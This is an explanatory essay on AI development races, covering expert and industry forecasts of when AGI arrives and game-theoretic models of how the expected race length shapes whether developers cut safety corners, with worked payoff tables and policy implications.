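Some Chinese companies have publicly stated aims that go beyond applications. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI, which might be two, five or ten years away. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the main goal of the company's AI strategy. That September, he presented a plan to go on to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Alibaba sells computing services to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to talk this way. Still, the professor's description doesn't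 fit every large Chinese developer.

Chinese government policy puts more weight on adoption. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a guideline called "AI Plus", which calls for AI devices and agents to reach a usage rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government could set such targets because it thinks AGI is far away, or because it thinks using AI widely will matter more than inventing the best system, so the targets are weak evidence of when officials expect AGI. In the race model, wide adoption mainly increases the market benefit b, which developers earn along the way, while reaching AGI first wins the prize B.

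Chinese officials also want to lead, and in a 2017 national plan they set a goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Setting that goal doesn't necessarily mean they expect anyone to have won the race by then.

### Company researchers and academics

The clearest division in the interviews was between companies and universities. Most of the researchers at leading AI companies thought steady improvements would lead to AI that does AI research, while academics more often thought this would require conceptual breakthroughs. Field and colleagues attribute the difference partly to what people can comfortably talk about at work. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues and that their employers encouraged it. One participant said academics who raise the subject risk being treated as crackpots.

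The interviews covered only 25 people: seven then working at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Of the 182 people invited, these 25 agreed to take part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are better evidence of why people hold these views than of how common the views are.

Larger surveys find less difference between people with different types of employer. Grace and colleagues checked whether several characteristics, including working in industry, were linked to earlier or later predicted dates, and the only link they report is with having been educated in Asia. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, people working in firms were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI, but also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% compared with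 4%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. However, their category of firms covers far more than the few frontier companies, where confidence could still be unusually high.

The same survey found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, and researchers could think it inevitable without expecting it soon. Still, those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey can't show whether the belief leads people to want speed or wanting speed leads to the belief.

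Many researchers also doubt that current methods are enough to produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76% thought that scaling up those methods was unlikely to produce it. In the October 2026 poll of 103 researchers that Playtech reported on, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% held both views, so some researchers who think a breakthrough is needed may still expect one soon.

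### The dates company leaders give

Public statements by the heads of AI companies give earlier dates than most surveys, although they differ from each other too:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days". If that means two to four thousand, it gives a date between 2030 and 2035.
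- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in March 2025 that AGI was probably five to ten years away, which gives about the same range.

Comparing these dates with a survey's 50% date can exaggerate the difference, because "as early as 2026" describes the early end of a range. The closest survey figure is the year by which researchers see a 10% chance of HLMI, which was 2027 in the 2023 survey. Amodei's milestone is also easier to reach. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, whereas HLMI has to do every task, including physical work, more cheaply than people.

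But differences in wording don't fully explain the disagreement. Anthropic told the government what it expected, which is a stronger claim than saying what could happen early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the LEAP panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Disagreement between the panel's experts made up roughly half of the variation in their forecasts.

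The gap may partly reflect who goes to work at these companies. Participants at AI companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for industry. If so, the people making decisions in the race will tend to be those who expect early dates, whether or not they are right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field, in which case the gap between company leaders and the whole profession could be larger than it looks.

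Leaders may also know things that outsiders don't. One interviewed researcher said that people inside the companies remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and which sceptical arguments turned out to be false. But seeing a model before its release gives a head start of perhaps months, while the gap between some leaders' forecasts and the surveys is closer to two decades. To explain that gap, insiders would have to know something about where progress leads, beyond what the next model can do.

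Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting what happened in 2025. The comparison didn't separate insiders from outsiders, so it is only indirect evidence about how those groups differ. Accuracy over one year also doesn't settle who is right about the long run. Epoch AI points out that large benchmark gains may or may not lead to broad effects on society, so two people could agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI.

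An early date also makes an AI company more attractive to investors, and some of the sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed said companies exaggerate for this reason. One start-up founder said the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year. However, company researchers were also confident about automated AI research in anonymous interviews, where they had no need to impress investors. Some people in the industry also publicly give late dates. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, for example, argues that AGI is several decades away.

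The LEAP panel includes superforecasters, whose reputation depends on being accurate. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. So on this narrow milestone, people who don't run AI companies can also expect earlier dates than experts do. For AGI, superforecasters' dates were only three years earlier than experts', and still much later than the earliest dates that company leaders give.

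Selection seems the best supported of these explanations, because it fits both the anonymous interviews and the forecasting records. But the evidence is thin, and commercial interest could still influence what leaders say in public. A rival would want to know whether a leader's stated date is sincere, because a leader who expects to finish in two years will probably hurry, while one who names an early date to please investors might not.

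### Will a few actors stay ahead?

Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues worried that the first company with self-improving AI would keep its lead permanently. Others doubted that any company could keep its lead, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries independently. When asked about AI that could speed up AI research, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep it for internal use. If they are right, rivals might not know that a company has it.

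The closest survey evidence on future dominance comes from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from foreign policy experts, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents used a slider that ran from two or three actors to dozens to show how many they thought would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035.

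Of the experts, 46% expected the capability to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread. Only 10% placed the slider between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale, compared with about 20% if the answers had been evenly spread. This looks like disagreement rather than uncertainty, although respondents also said they weren't very confident. Brandt and Segal suggest that the experts may disagree about whether larger models will keep getting better, or may define spreading differently.

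The survey doesn't show how many experts expect a single winner, because even the most concentrated outcome they could choose had two or three actors, who could keep competing with each other. Respondents were also asked about building advanced AI in general, not about dominance of a particular field. A company could dominate drug design, for instance, using a model that dozens of others can build.

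The survey also can't be used to compare American and Chinese views on this, because 84% of the respondents who gave their location were in North America and only 3% were in East Asia and the Pacific. Expectations differed widely by age. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 and over. The narrow overall majority for spreading depends on the large number of respondents in the oldest group. Among those aged 35 to 64, about 57% expected concentration.

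CFR also asked which events would change the outcome. More than 65% of respondents thought that a major open-source release would spread the capability, 53% thought that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it, and 43% thought that a binding international treaty would concentrate it. Brandt and Segal think the respondents who expected this of a treaty may have been thinking of nuclear arms control agreements, which tried to limit how many countries had the weapon. An AI treaty that worked the same way could make it more valuable to have the technology before the treaty is signed.

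## How the expected length of a race changes the choice to cut corners

Forecasts of when an AI race will end can differ by decades, but this matters to a developer's safety decisions only if the length of the race changes which choice benefits the developer more. In Han and colleagues' model, it often does. Most of their results come from comparing the prize divided by the number of rounds in the race (B/W) with the market benefit available in each round (b).

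### What one round pays

The model has seven quantities. Han and colleagues use the values on the right for illustration, and the worked example below uses them too.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rounds a safe developer needs to finish | varies |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Market benefit that the competitors share each round | 4 |
| c | Cost of safety work per round | 1 |
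| s | Speed of unsafe development (safe development has speed 1) | 1.5 |
| p_r | Chance that a developer who is always unsafe suffers a setback and loses everything | 0.6 |
| p_fo | Chance per round that customers find out about unsafe development and reject the product | 0.1 |

The chance of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which a developer is unsafe, so a developer that skips safety work half the time has a setback probability of half of p_r. Being detected is less severe than a setback, because the developer loses only that round's income.

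Two developers divide the market in proportion to their speed. If Alder and Birch are the only competitors, one round pays Alder:

| Alder's choice | Birch is safe | Birch is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c = 1 | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c = 0.84 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) = 2.16 | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 = 1.98 |

If both are safe, each gets half the market and pays for safety work. If only Birch is unsafe, Alder usually gets the smaller share, 1.6, but it gets the whole market of 4 in the one round in ten when customers catch Birch. Alder's revenue therefore averages 1.84, or 0.84 after the cost of safety. If both are unsafe, Alder earns 2 when customers catch neither, 4 when they catch only Birch, and nothing when they catch Alder.

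With these values, unsafe development pays more in any single round, whatever Birch does. Safety can pay only because it avoids the setback.

### What a whole race pays

Han and colleagues compare strategies by their average payoff per round. Two developers who are always safe finish together after W rounds and split the prize B, which adds B/(2W) to each one's average. An unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds, so winning the whole prize adds sB/W to its average, but it keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p_r.

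| Alder's strategy | Birch is always safe | Birch is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + 1 | 0.84 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + 2.16) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + 1.98) |

Averaging developers' payoffs over the number of rounds makes finishing early valuable in itself, as it would be for a company that goes straight on to another race. Using total payoffs instead would give different thresholds.

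A third strategy, *conditionally safe*, is safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. Two conditionally safe developers are safe throughout. Against an always-unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer earns 0.84 in the first round and 1.98 in each later round. It never wins the prize, because the rival gains half a step on it in the first round and both move at the same speed afterwards.

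### How imitation selects a strategy

Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers, usually 100, who race in pairs and sometimes compare results. A developer copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β measures how strongly earnings influence the decision. With β at 0.1, a developer copies someone who earns 10 more 73% of the time, and someone who earns the same half the time.

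Developers sometimes try a strategy at random. If this is rare enough, the new strategy either dies out or spreads to everyone before the next experiment, so the population nearly always uses a single strategy. The long-run result depends on which strategy takes over more easily. With two strategies and a large population, that is the risk-dominant one, which is the strategy whose row in the table above has the larger total.

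### When the finish is near

In a short race, the prize per round is so large that b, c and p_fo hardly matter. Two safe developers get B/(2W) each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) each. The safe pair does better when 1 > (1 − p_r)s, which means:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

But imitation may not lead developers there. Against an even mix of rivals, a safe developer gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets all of it from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one. That is three times as much, and it arrives s times as fast. Safe development is therefore risk-dominant only when 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or:

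p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

These two thresholds divide short races into three zones. For unsafe development that is one and a half times as fast as safe development, they are:

| Zone | Setback risk p_r | Better for the developers as a group | What imitation selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Compliance | Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

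Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone, developers already act safely, and in the innovation zone, a safety rule would make them worse off.

Conditionally safe players, who start out careful and then copy their rival, don't help in a short race. They have to meet the same threshold as players who are always safe, because one careful round at the start is enough to lose the prize. In many repeated games, the threat of retaliation deters bad behaviour, but here the rival wins before the other player can retaliate.

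More competitors make the dilemma worse. With N developers, the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five developers, the upper threshold is 0.94, while the lower threshold stays at 0.33. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones.

The safety cost c also drops out of both thresholds. In a short race, Alder's reason to skip a six-month review is the delay, so a government that paid for all of Alder's safety work would barely affect Alder's choice unless the money also made the work faster.

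### From a short race to a long one

In the worked example, a short race with a setback risk of 0.6 falls in the dilemma zone. This table shows how Alder's average payoff per round changes across three race lengths. All the numbers in the example are calculated from the published formulas.

| W | Both safe | Only Birch unsafe | Only Alder unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.0 | 0.84 | 60.9 | 30.8 |
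| 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| 100,000 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

In a race of 100 rounds, Alder and Birch are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 10,000 rounds they are in a coordination game, and at 100,000 rounds each does best by being safe, whatever the other does. So the three small games introduced earlier can all describe the same technology, with the same risk and the same rivals, in races of different lengths.

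Safe development is risk-dominant when the safe row has a larger total than the unsafe row. If x is the prize per round, B/W, the safe row adds up to 0.5x + 1.84 and the unsafe row to 0.4 × (2.25x + 4.14), or 0.9x + 1.656. The safe total is larger when x is below 0.46, so W must exceed about 21,700 rounds.

This threshold is easier to interpret in money, because a round has no fixed length in days. Over 21,700 rounds, the market pays out about 87,000, nearly nine times the prize. On these numbers, always-safe developers do better only if ordinary business during the race is worth several times the prize.

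The incentive to cut corners changes gradually as the expected race gets longer. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at about 7,400 rounds, and safe development becomes the best choice whatever other developers do at about 62,500. Even at 100,000 rounds, a population of 100 developers choosing only between always safe and always unsafe would still be unsafe about a third of the time (with β at 0.1), because the payoffs are so close that developers often copy the strategy with the lower payoff.

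Conditionally safe developers start to do better than always-unsafe ones at a much shorter race length, about 2,900 rounds. Between 2,900 and 21,700 rounds, the population tends to cycle. Unsafe developers displace always-safe ones, conditionally safe developers displace the unsafe ones, and always-safe developers then drift back in because they act just like conditionally safe ones when everyone is behaving safely.

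Han and colleagues conclude that the exact date of supremacy isn't crucial, only whether it comes early or late. This holds for races well inside either regime. If one forecaster expects 100 rounds and another 700, both should expect a prisoner's dilemma. But the number of rounds, W, has to grow by a factor of about 8.5 between the end of the prisoner's dilemma and the point where safety is always the best reply. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle 70% of researchers' estimates of the time until high-level machine intelligence spanned a factor of about seven. A disagreement of that size could lead one person to expect a prisoner's dilemma and another to expect a race close to the point where safety is always the best reply.

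### When the finish is far away

In a very long race, the prize per round shrinks to almost nothing, so the better choice depends almost entirely on the payoffs from each round. If customers never detect unsafe development, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p_r, the risk that safety work removes, is greater than 2c/b, the share of income that safety work costs. In the example, each safe developer spends 1 out of an income of 2, so the threshold is 0.5.

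Speed, which set both thresholds in the short race, drops out of this comparison. It still matters somewhat to an always-safe developer with an unsafe rival, because the faster rival takes more of the market. Detection now has much more influence. The table shows how high the setback risk must be, in a very long race, for each statement to hold (again by arithmetic from the published formulas):

| Chance of detection per round | Safe is better for the group | Always safe is selected over unsafe | Conditionally safe is selected over unsafe |
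|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | At any risk | 0.17 |

In a long race, raising the chance of detection from 0 to 0.5 is enough to make always-safe developers win at any level of risk. The same change would do almost nothing in a short race, because a developer can still finish first and collect the prize after customers catch it cutting corners. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher penalty, in which a detected developer loses its market income for many later rounds. This worked as well as perfect detection in the long race but had no effect in the short one.

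The table also shows that with a detection chance of 0.1 and a setback risk between 0.25 and 0.49, conditionally safe developers displace unsafe ones even though the group would earn more if everyone were unsafe. This reverses the usual dilemma, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in this range, for instance by monitoring less.

One reason to be cautious about this advice is that the "group" includes only the developers, so the calculation leaves out harm to customers and bystanders. Another is that the result depends on safety work being very expensive. If safety work cost a tenth of each developer's income instead of half, the threshold at which safety is better for the group would fall from 0.49 to 0.09, and hardly any risks would be worth encouraging.

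Part of the result comes from how the formulas treat conditionally safe players. Against an unsafe rival, such a player is unsafe in every round after the first, yet its published payoff includes no chance of a setback. This makes sense if only winners suffer setbacks, as the later papers describe. If these players ran the same risk as anyone else who skips safety work, their threshold in a long race would rise to exactly the level at which safety is better for the group, and they would no longer cause too much caution. However, always-safe players also cause too much caution once the chance of detection is above about 0.18. When customers reject an unsafe product, a safe rival takes over the sales, so being safe brings it business that the group as a whole doesn't gain.

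### One rule, two effects

Suppose a regulator can force every developer to be safe, and the setback risk is 0.4. In a race of 100 rounds, imitation would lead developers to be unsafe and earn about 46 per round each. The rule would raise this to 51. In a race of a million rounds, two unsafe developers would earn 1.19 each and two safe ones 1.0, so the same rule would reduce their earnings by about 16%. According to the formulas, two developers earn more by both being safe only if the race is shorter than about 2,700 rounds.

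The two races have the same risk and technology and differ only in length. In the short race, safety work costs very little compared with the prize, and two safe developers share the prize with no danger of losing it. In the long race, they pay for safety work a million times, and the prize is too small to make up for the cost.

A regulator can also make the opposite mistake by expecting a long race and relying on inspections and product bans, which work well in long races. If the race turns out to be short, developers will accept the bans as a minor loss compared with winning. Two officials who agree about how dangerous a technology is could therefore disagree about what to do, because they expect the race to end at different times.

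### Sanctions and rewards

Since speed decides short races, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens if safe developers can change their rivals' speed. A punisher slows down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Both lose some of their own speed by doing so.

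Punishment can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. If it is severe enough to stop both of them, safe development becomes risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone. An unsafe developer that meets a punisher never finishes, so it never gets the prize. Two punishers have no reason to punish each other, so they finish together. In most models of cooperation, by contrast, punishment helps only if it hurts the punisher much less than the target.

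In the innovation zone, if punishment slows the punisher only a little and its target a lot, punishers displace unsafe developers even though the group would earn more by taking the risk. Rewards don't have this side effect, but they must give the rival more speed than the rewarder loses. The threshold for rewarders to beat unsafe developers is then 1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3s). If a rewarder gives up 1.5 units of speed to give its rival 3, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

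Rewarders always remain rare because developers who accept rewards without giving any earn more. Rewarders displace unsafe developers, and ordinary safe developers then displace the rewarders. In the innovation zone, unsafe developers then displace the safe ones, which is the best outcome for the group.

Han and his coauthors prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. In most of the dilemma zone, sanctions reduce unsafe development at least as well as rewards do. This advice applies only to short races, because the analysis assumes that the prize for winning is worth more than the income earned during the race.

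Sanctions are hard to aim at the dilemma zone alone. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) point out in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that a regulator would have to know, before the technology exists, both the risk and the speed gained from taking it. By the time a technology's effects are known, it may be too widespread to control. They propose punishing only developers that break a voluntary safety pledge.

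### Developers of unequal influence

In the original model, any developer can meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed up to about a thousand developers on networks. Each developer races separately against every neighbour and copies only neighbours. On a square grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe development was much less common in the dilemma zone of the short race.

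A likely reason is that a hub's neighbours copy its choice, which then affects the hub's own earnings. In the example with 100 rounds, an unsafe hub earns about 61 from each safe neighbour, but only 31 once that neighbour has copied it. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 51 from each. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the benefit largely disappeared. So the effect depends on hubs being richer as well as better connected.

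They then made some developers always act safely, whatever their rivals earned, starting with the best-connected ones, the hubs. In the short race, making a few hubs safe greatly reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone but reduced it much less in the innovation zone. A regulator unsure which zone it was in could therefore start with the hubs with fairly little downside.

The same policy was too strong in the long race, where converting the single largest hub usually made the entire population safe, even when the group would have earned more by taking risks. Even before anyone was converted, unequal networks allowed some unsafe development to continue in long races at risk levels where safety was better for everyone.

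It isn't clear how much the network results apply to the companies building the most advanced AI. A hub in these simulations takes part in dozens of races and can win a prize in each, like a large firm that competes in many separate markets. The three companies that have traded the lead in general-purpose models are too few to form a network with hubs. The results are a better fit for the many firms that make specialised AI products.

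### What happens if the assumptions change

One assumption matters more to the dilemma than it appears to in the formulas: if an unsafe developer finishes first and then suffers a setback, the prize disappears and the careful rival gets nothing. Real races often continue after a setback. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

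Suppose the safe developer gets the prize whenever its unsafe rival fails. A developer that expects unsafe rivals to fail then has a good reason to be careful even when the race will end soon. By the same arithmetic as before, the upper threshold in a short race falls from 0.78 to 0.54, so the worked example, with its risk of 0.6, is no longer in the dilemma zone. At 100 rounds, Alder now does best by choosing the opposite of what Birch chooses, and a large population would settle with about three quarters of developers choosing safety.

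The model also assumes that a setback hurts only the developer who caused it, which fits the Cruise case. Han and colleagues also tested setbacks that cost the safe rival some or all of its earnings. The thresholds for short races stayed the same, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival had already lost the prize and had little else to lose. In long races, unsafe development became more common, because being careful no longer protected a developer from its rival's accidents.

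Their version of shared risk is incomplete, though, because two unsafe developers still don't endanger each other. If either one's accident could ruin both, and the accidents were independent, both would survive with probability (1 − p_r)². In a short race, the dilemma zone would then run from about 0.18 to 0.71. Safety would be better for the group at much lower risk, and imitation would still select unsafe development over most of that range.

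Every developer in a race faces the same W, but in the model none of them needs to know or believe anything about it, because W determines what developers earn and they copy whoever has earned more. This reasonably describes an industry with many similar races, such as drug development. In a race that happens only once, developers have no earlier winners to copy and have to act on what they expect. The payoff tables can still describe their choice if W stands for the expected length, but two rivals may expect different lengths and therefore different payoffs.

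W also stays fixed throughout the race. Han and colleagues acknowledge that exposed misconduct or a loss of public trust could delay supremacy for everyone. If a scandal doubled the race in the worked example from 15,000 rounds to 30,000, safe development would become risk-dominant. Accidents would then make the survivors more careful, an effect that a model with a fixed W can't show.

The model leaves out much else about AI races. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, notes that they focus on winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems may coexist. It also says they neglect social influences, such as what users expect and how closely regulators watch.

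No one has measured the main quantities for a real AI race. Han writes that even a regulator who knew the time-scale would have to estimate the risk and the gain from cutting corners, and that the data usually don't exist early on. The three zones are therefore better evidence about which facts matter than about which zone a real race is in.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the only direct test so far of how people respond to the risk. The researchers paid volunteers to play a short version of the race with c, b and s set as in the example. They found no significant difference in unsafe choices between a maximum setback risk of 60% and one of 90%. With the experiment's payoffs, always-safe play becomes risk-dominant over always-unsafe play at a risk of about 66%, so the two groups should have behaved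 differently if people followed the simple model. A version of the model with conditional strategies and much more random behaviour reproduced the small difference, but the researchers chose its settings to fit the results.

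## What happens when developers expect different finish dates

Each payoff table in the previous section uses a single race length, W, so it can't describe both Alder and Birch, one of which expects the race to end in two years and the other in twenty. AI-race models generally assume that all competitors agree on when the race will end, and there appears to be no published model in which rivals expect different dates. A few models come close, and economists have studied similar disagreements in other settings.

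### What published models leave out

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development in every round until one of them builds AGI. The model shows how the countries' incentives change with the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, but it assumes both countries always agree on that chance. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limitations of their analysis. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe this model as accounting for beliefs about AGI timelines. They also leave unequal beliefs to future work in their own model, in which two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligence.

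An influential earlier model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, varies what competitors know. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) lists its three cases: a competitor knows nobody's capability, only its own, or everyone's. The uncertainty is about who is ahead, not about when the race will end. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews more recent models, which cover topics such as hidden capabilities, the price of computing power and an industry split among many firms.

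*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) offers the most useful method. In its model, developers divide computing power between performance and safety, and may disagree about how much of it a given level of safety requires. Each developer knows exactly what the others believe, but does what is best according to its own beliefs. Subsidising one developer's computing power usually makes a disaster less likely if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, but often makes a disaster more likely if it is only somewhat more worried than they are.

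Outside AI, economists usually assume a *common prior*, meaning that people start with the same probabilities and come to differ only because they see different evidence. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of research on competing firms, reports evidence that firms' beliefs differ substantially and are biased. *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023) models two colleagues who have no common prior and believe in different technologies. Both work harder than they would if they agreed, because each thinks that good results will persuade the other. This result about teams doesn't carry over easily to a race, where convincing a rival that the finish is near may make it more reckless.

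*Climate Change Adaptation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2021) describes two competing firms that disagree about how severe the effects of climate change will be. How much each firm produces depends on both firms' beliefs. But with the payoffs of the AI race, a rival's belief matters only over a certain range of race lengths.

### Three bands

When Jensen and colleagues' rule is applied to W, each developer calculates its payoffs from the race length it expects, then chooses to be always safe or always unsafe. The other values are the same as in the worked example, including a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection chance of 0.1. The results below are calculated from Han and colleagues' formulas, for a case they did not study.

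Let x stand for the prize per round, B/W, as Alder sees it. Alder then expects these average payoffs:

| Alder's choice | Birch is safe | Birch is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5x + 1 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe | 0.6x + 0.864 | 0.3x + 0.792 |

The game changes at the same two race lengths as before, about 7,350 rounds (an x of 1.36) and 62,500 rounds (an x of 0.16), which divide developers' forecasts into three bands:

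| Band | Race length the developer expects | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Below 7,350 rounds | Unsafe, whatever its rival does |
| Middle | 7,350 to 62,500 rounds | The same as it expects of its rival |
| Far | Above 62,500 rounds | Safe, whatever its rival does |

A developer therefore needs to guess what its rival believes only if its own forecast is in the middle band. Suppose Alder expects 100 rounds and Birch expects 100,000. Alder will be unsafe and Birch will be safe, and neither would change its choice if it learned the other's forecast. If the race does last 100 rounds, Alder will earn about 61 per round and Birch 0.84.

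The boundaries are sharp partly because developers have only two choices. If they could choose any amount of safety work, as firms in the climate model can with production, a rival's belief would probably make some difference at every race length. Developers in the calculation also can't watch a rival and respond. If they could, Birch could start a long race carefully and decide after seeing what Alder does, which would make guessing less important, but in a short race it would respond too late to win.

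All three bands exist only if the setback risk is between about 0.58 and 0.67. Below 0.54, unsafe development is the best choice at every race length, so disagreement about dates makes no difference. Above 0.67, the near band disappears, because even a developer that expects a very short race does better by being safe if its rival is safe.

This range is narrow because safety work in the example costs half of each developer's income. If it cost a tenth, the three bands would exist at any risk from about 0.17 to 0.67. At a risk of 0.6, the middle band would then run from about 1,070 to 3,540 rounds. The longest race in that band is 3.3 times the shortest, so the sevenfold spread in researchers' forecasts could put one developer in the near band and another in the far band.

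### How unsafe development spreads

A developer in the middle band has a tipping point, the share of unsafe rivals above which it does better by being unsafe too. Setting the average payoffs of the two choices equal gives:

tipping point = (0.136 − 0.1x) / (0.088 + 0.2x)

A developer that expects 20,000 rounds has an x of 0.5, so its tipping point is 0.086/0.188, or about 46%, compared with about 13% for one that expects 10,000 rounds. Even a twofold difference in forecasts can greatly change how much hurrying by its rivals a developer will tolerate. Grace and colleagues got forecasts that differed by the same factor just by asking researchers the same question in two forms.

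Suppose half of a large population of developers expect 100 rounds and half expect 20,000. Those who expect 100 are unsafe whatever the others do. This means at least half of the other developers' rivals are unsafe, which is above their tipping point of 46%, so they are unsafe too. If every developer had expected the average, 10,050 rounds, they could all have been safe.

That comparison depends on which average is used, though. The geometric mean of 100 and 20,000 is about 1,414, and a population that agreed on that figure would be unsafe too. Even at the arithmetic mean of 10,050 rounds, safety would be fragile, because if 13% of developers cut corners, the rest would follow. Disagreement can also make a population safer. If everyone expects 5,000 rounds, everyone is unsafe, but any developers who came to expect 100,000 would switch to safe development and stay with it.

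When beliefs vary more gradually, unsafe development can spread in stages. In the following population, only 15% of developers are in the near band:

| Share of developers | Rounds they expect | Tipping point | Share unsafe once they switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5,000 | None (always unsafe) | 15% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 13% | 35% |
| 15% | 15,000 | 31% | 50% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 46% | 70% |
| 15% | 30,000 | 66% | 85% |
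| 15% | 100,000 | None (always safe) | 85% |

Each group that switches to unsafe development pushes the share of unsafe developers past the next group's tipping point. The original 15% was well below the tipping point for developers who expect 30,000 rounds, but the share reaches 70% by the time the others have switched.

If three of the 15 percentage points in the near band move to the group that expects 100,000 rounds, the remaining 12% are just too few to tip the developers who expect 10,000. If those developers all start out safe, unsafe behavior never starts to spread, and 88% of the population is safe instead of 15%. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the same mechanism in 1978, in crowds where each person joins a riot once enough others have. He showed that two groups with nearly identical attitudes can behave very differently. A survey of AI developers' average timelines could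 therefore miss the small group whose beliefs decide the outcome.

### Beliefs about what rivals believe

In the cases so far, developers knew what their rivals expected. In practice, they have to guess, and a wrong guess can be enough to make both sides unsafe. Suppose Alder and Birch both expect 20,000 rounds, but Birch thinks there is a 50% chance that Alder expects 100. That is above Birch's tipping point, so Birch cuts corners. If Alder knows about Birch's suspicion, it expects Birch to be unsafe and cuts corners as well, even though both expect a long race.

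Even if Birch privately learns the truth, nothing improves unless Alder knows that Birch has learned it. Otherwise, Alder would still expect Birch to cut corners and would keep cutting corners itself. Both need *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other expects a long race, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Abraham and colleagues argue that countries will have an incentive to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. In the middle band, developers would also need common knowledge of each other's timelines.

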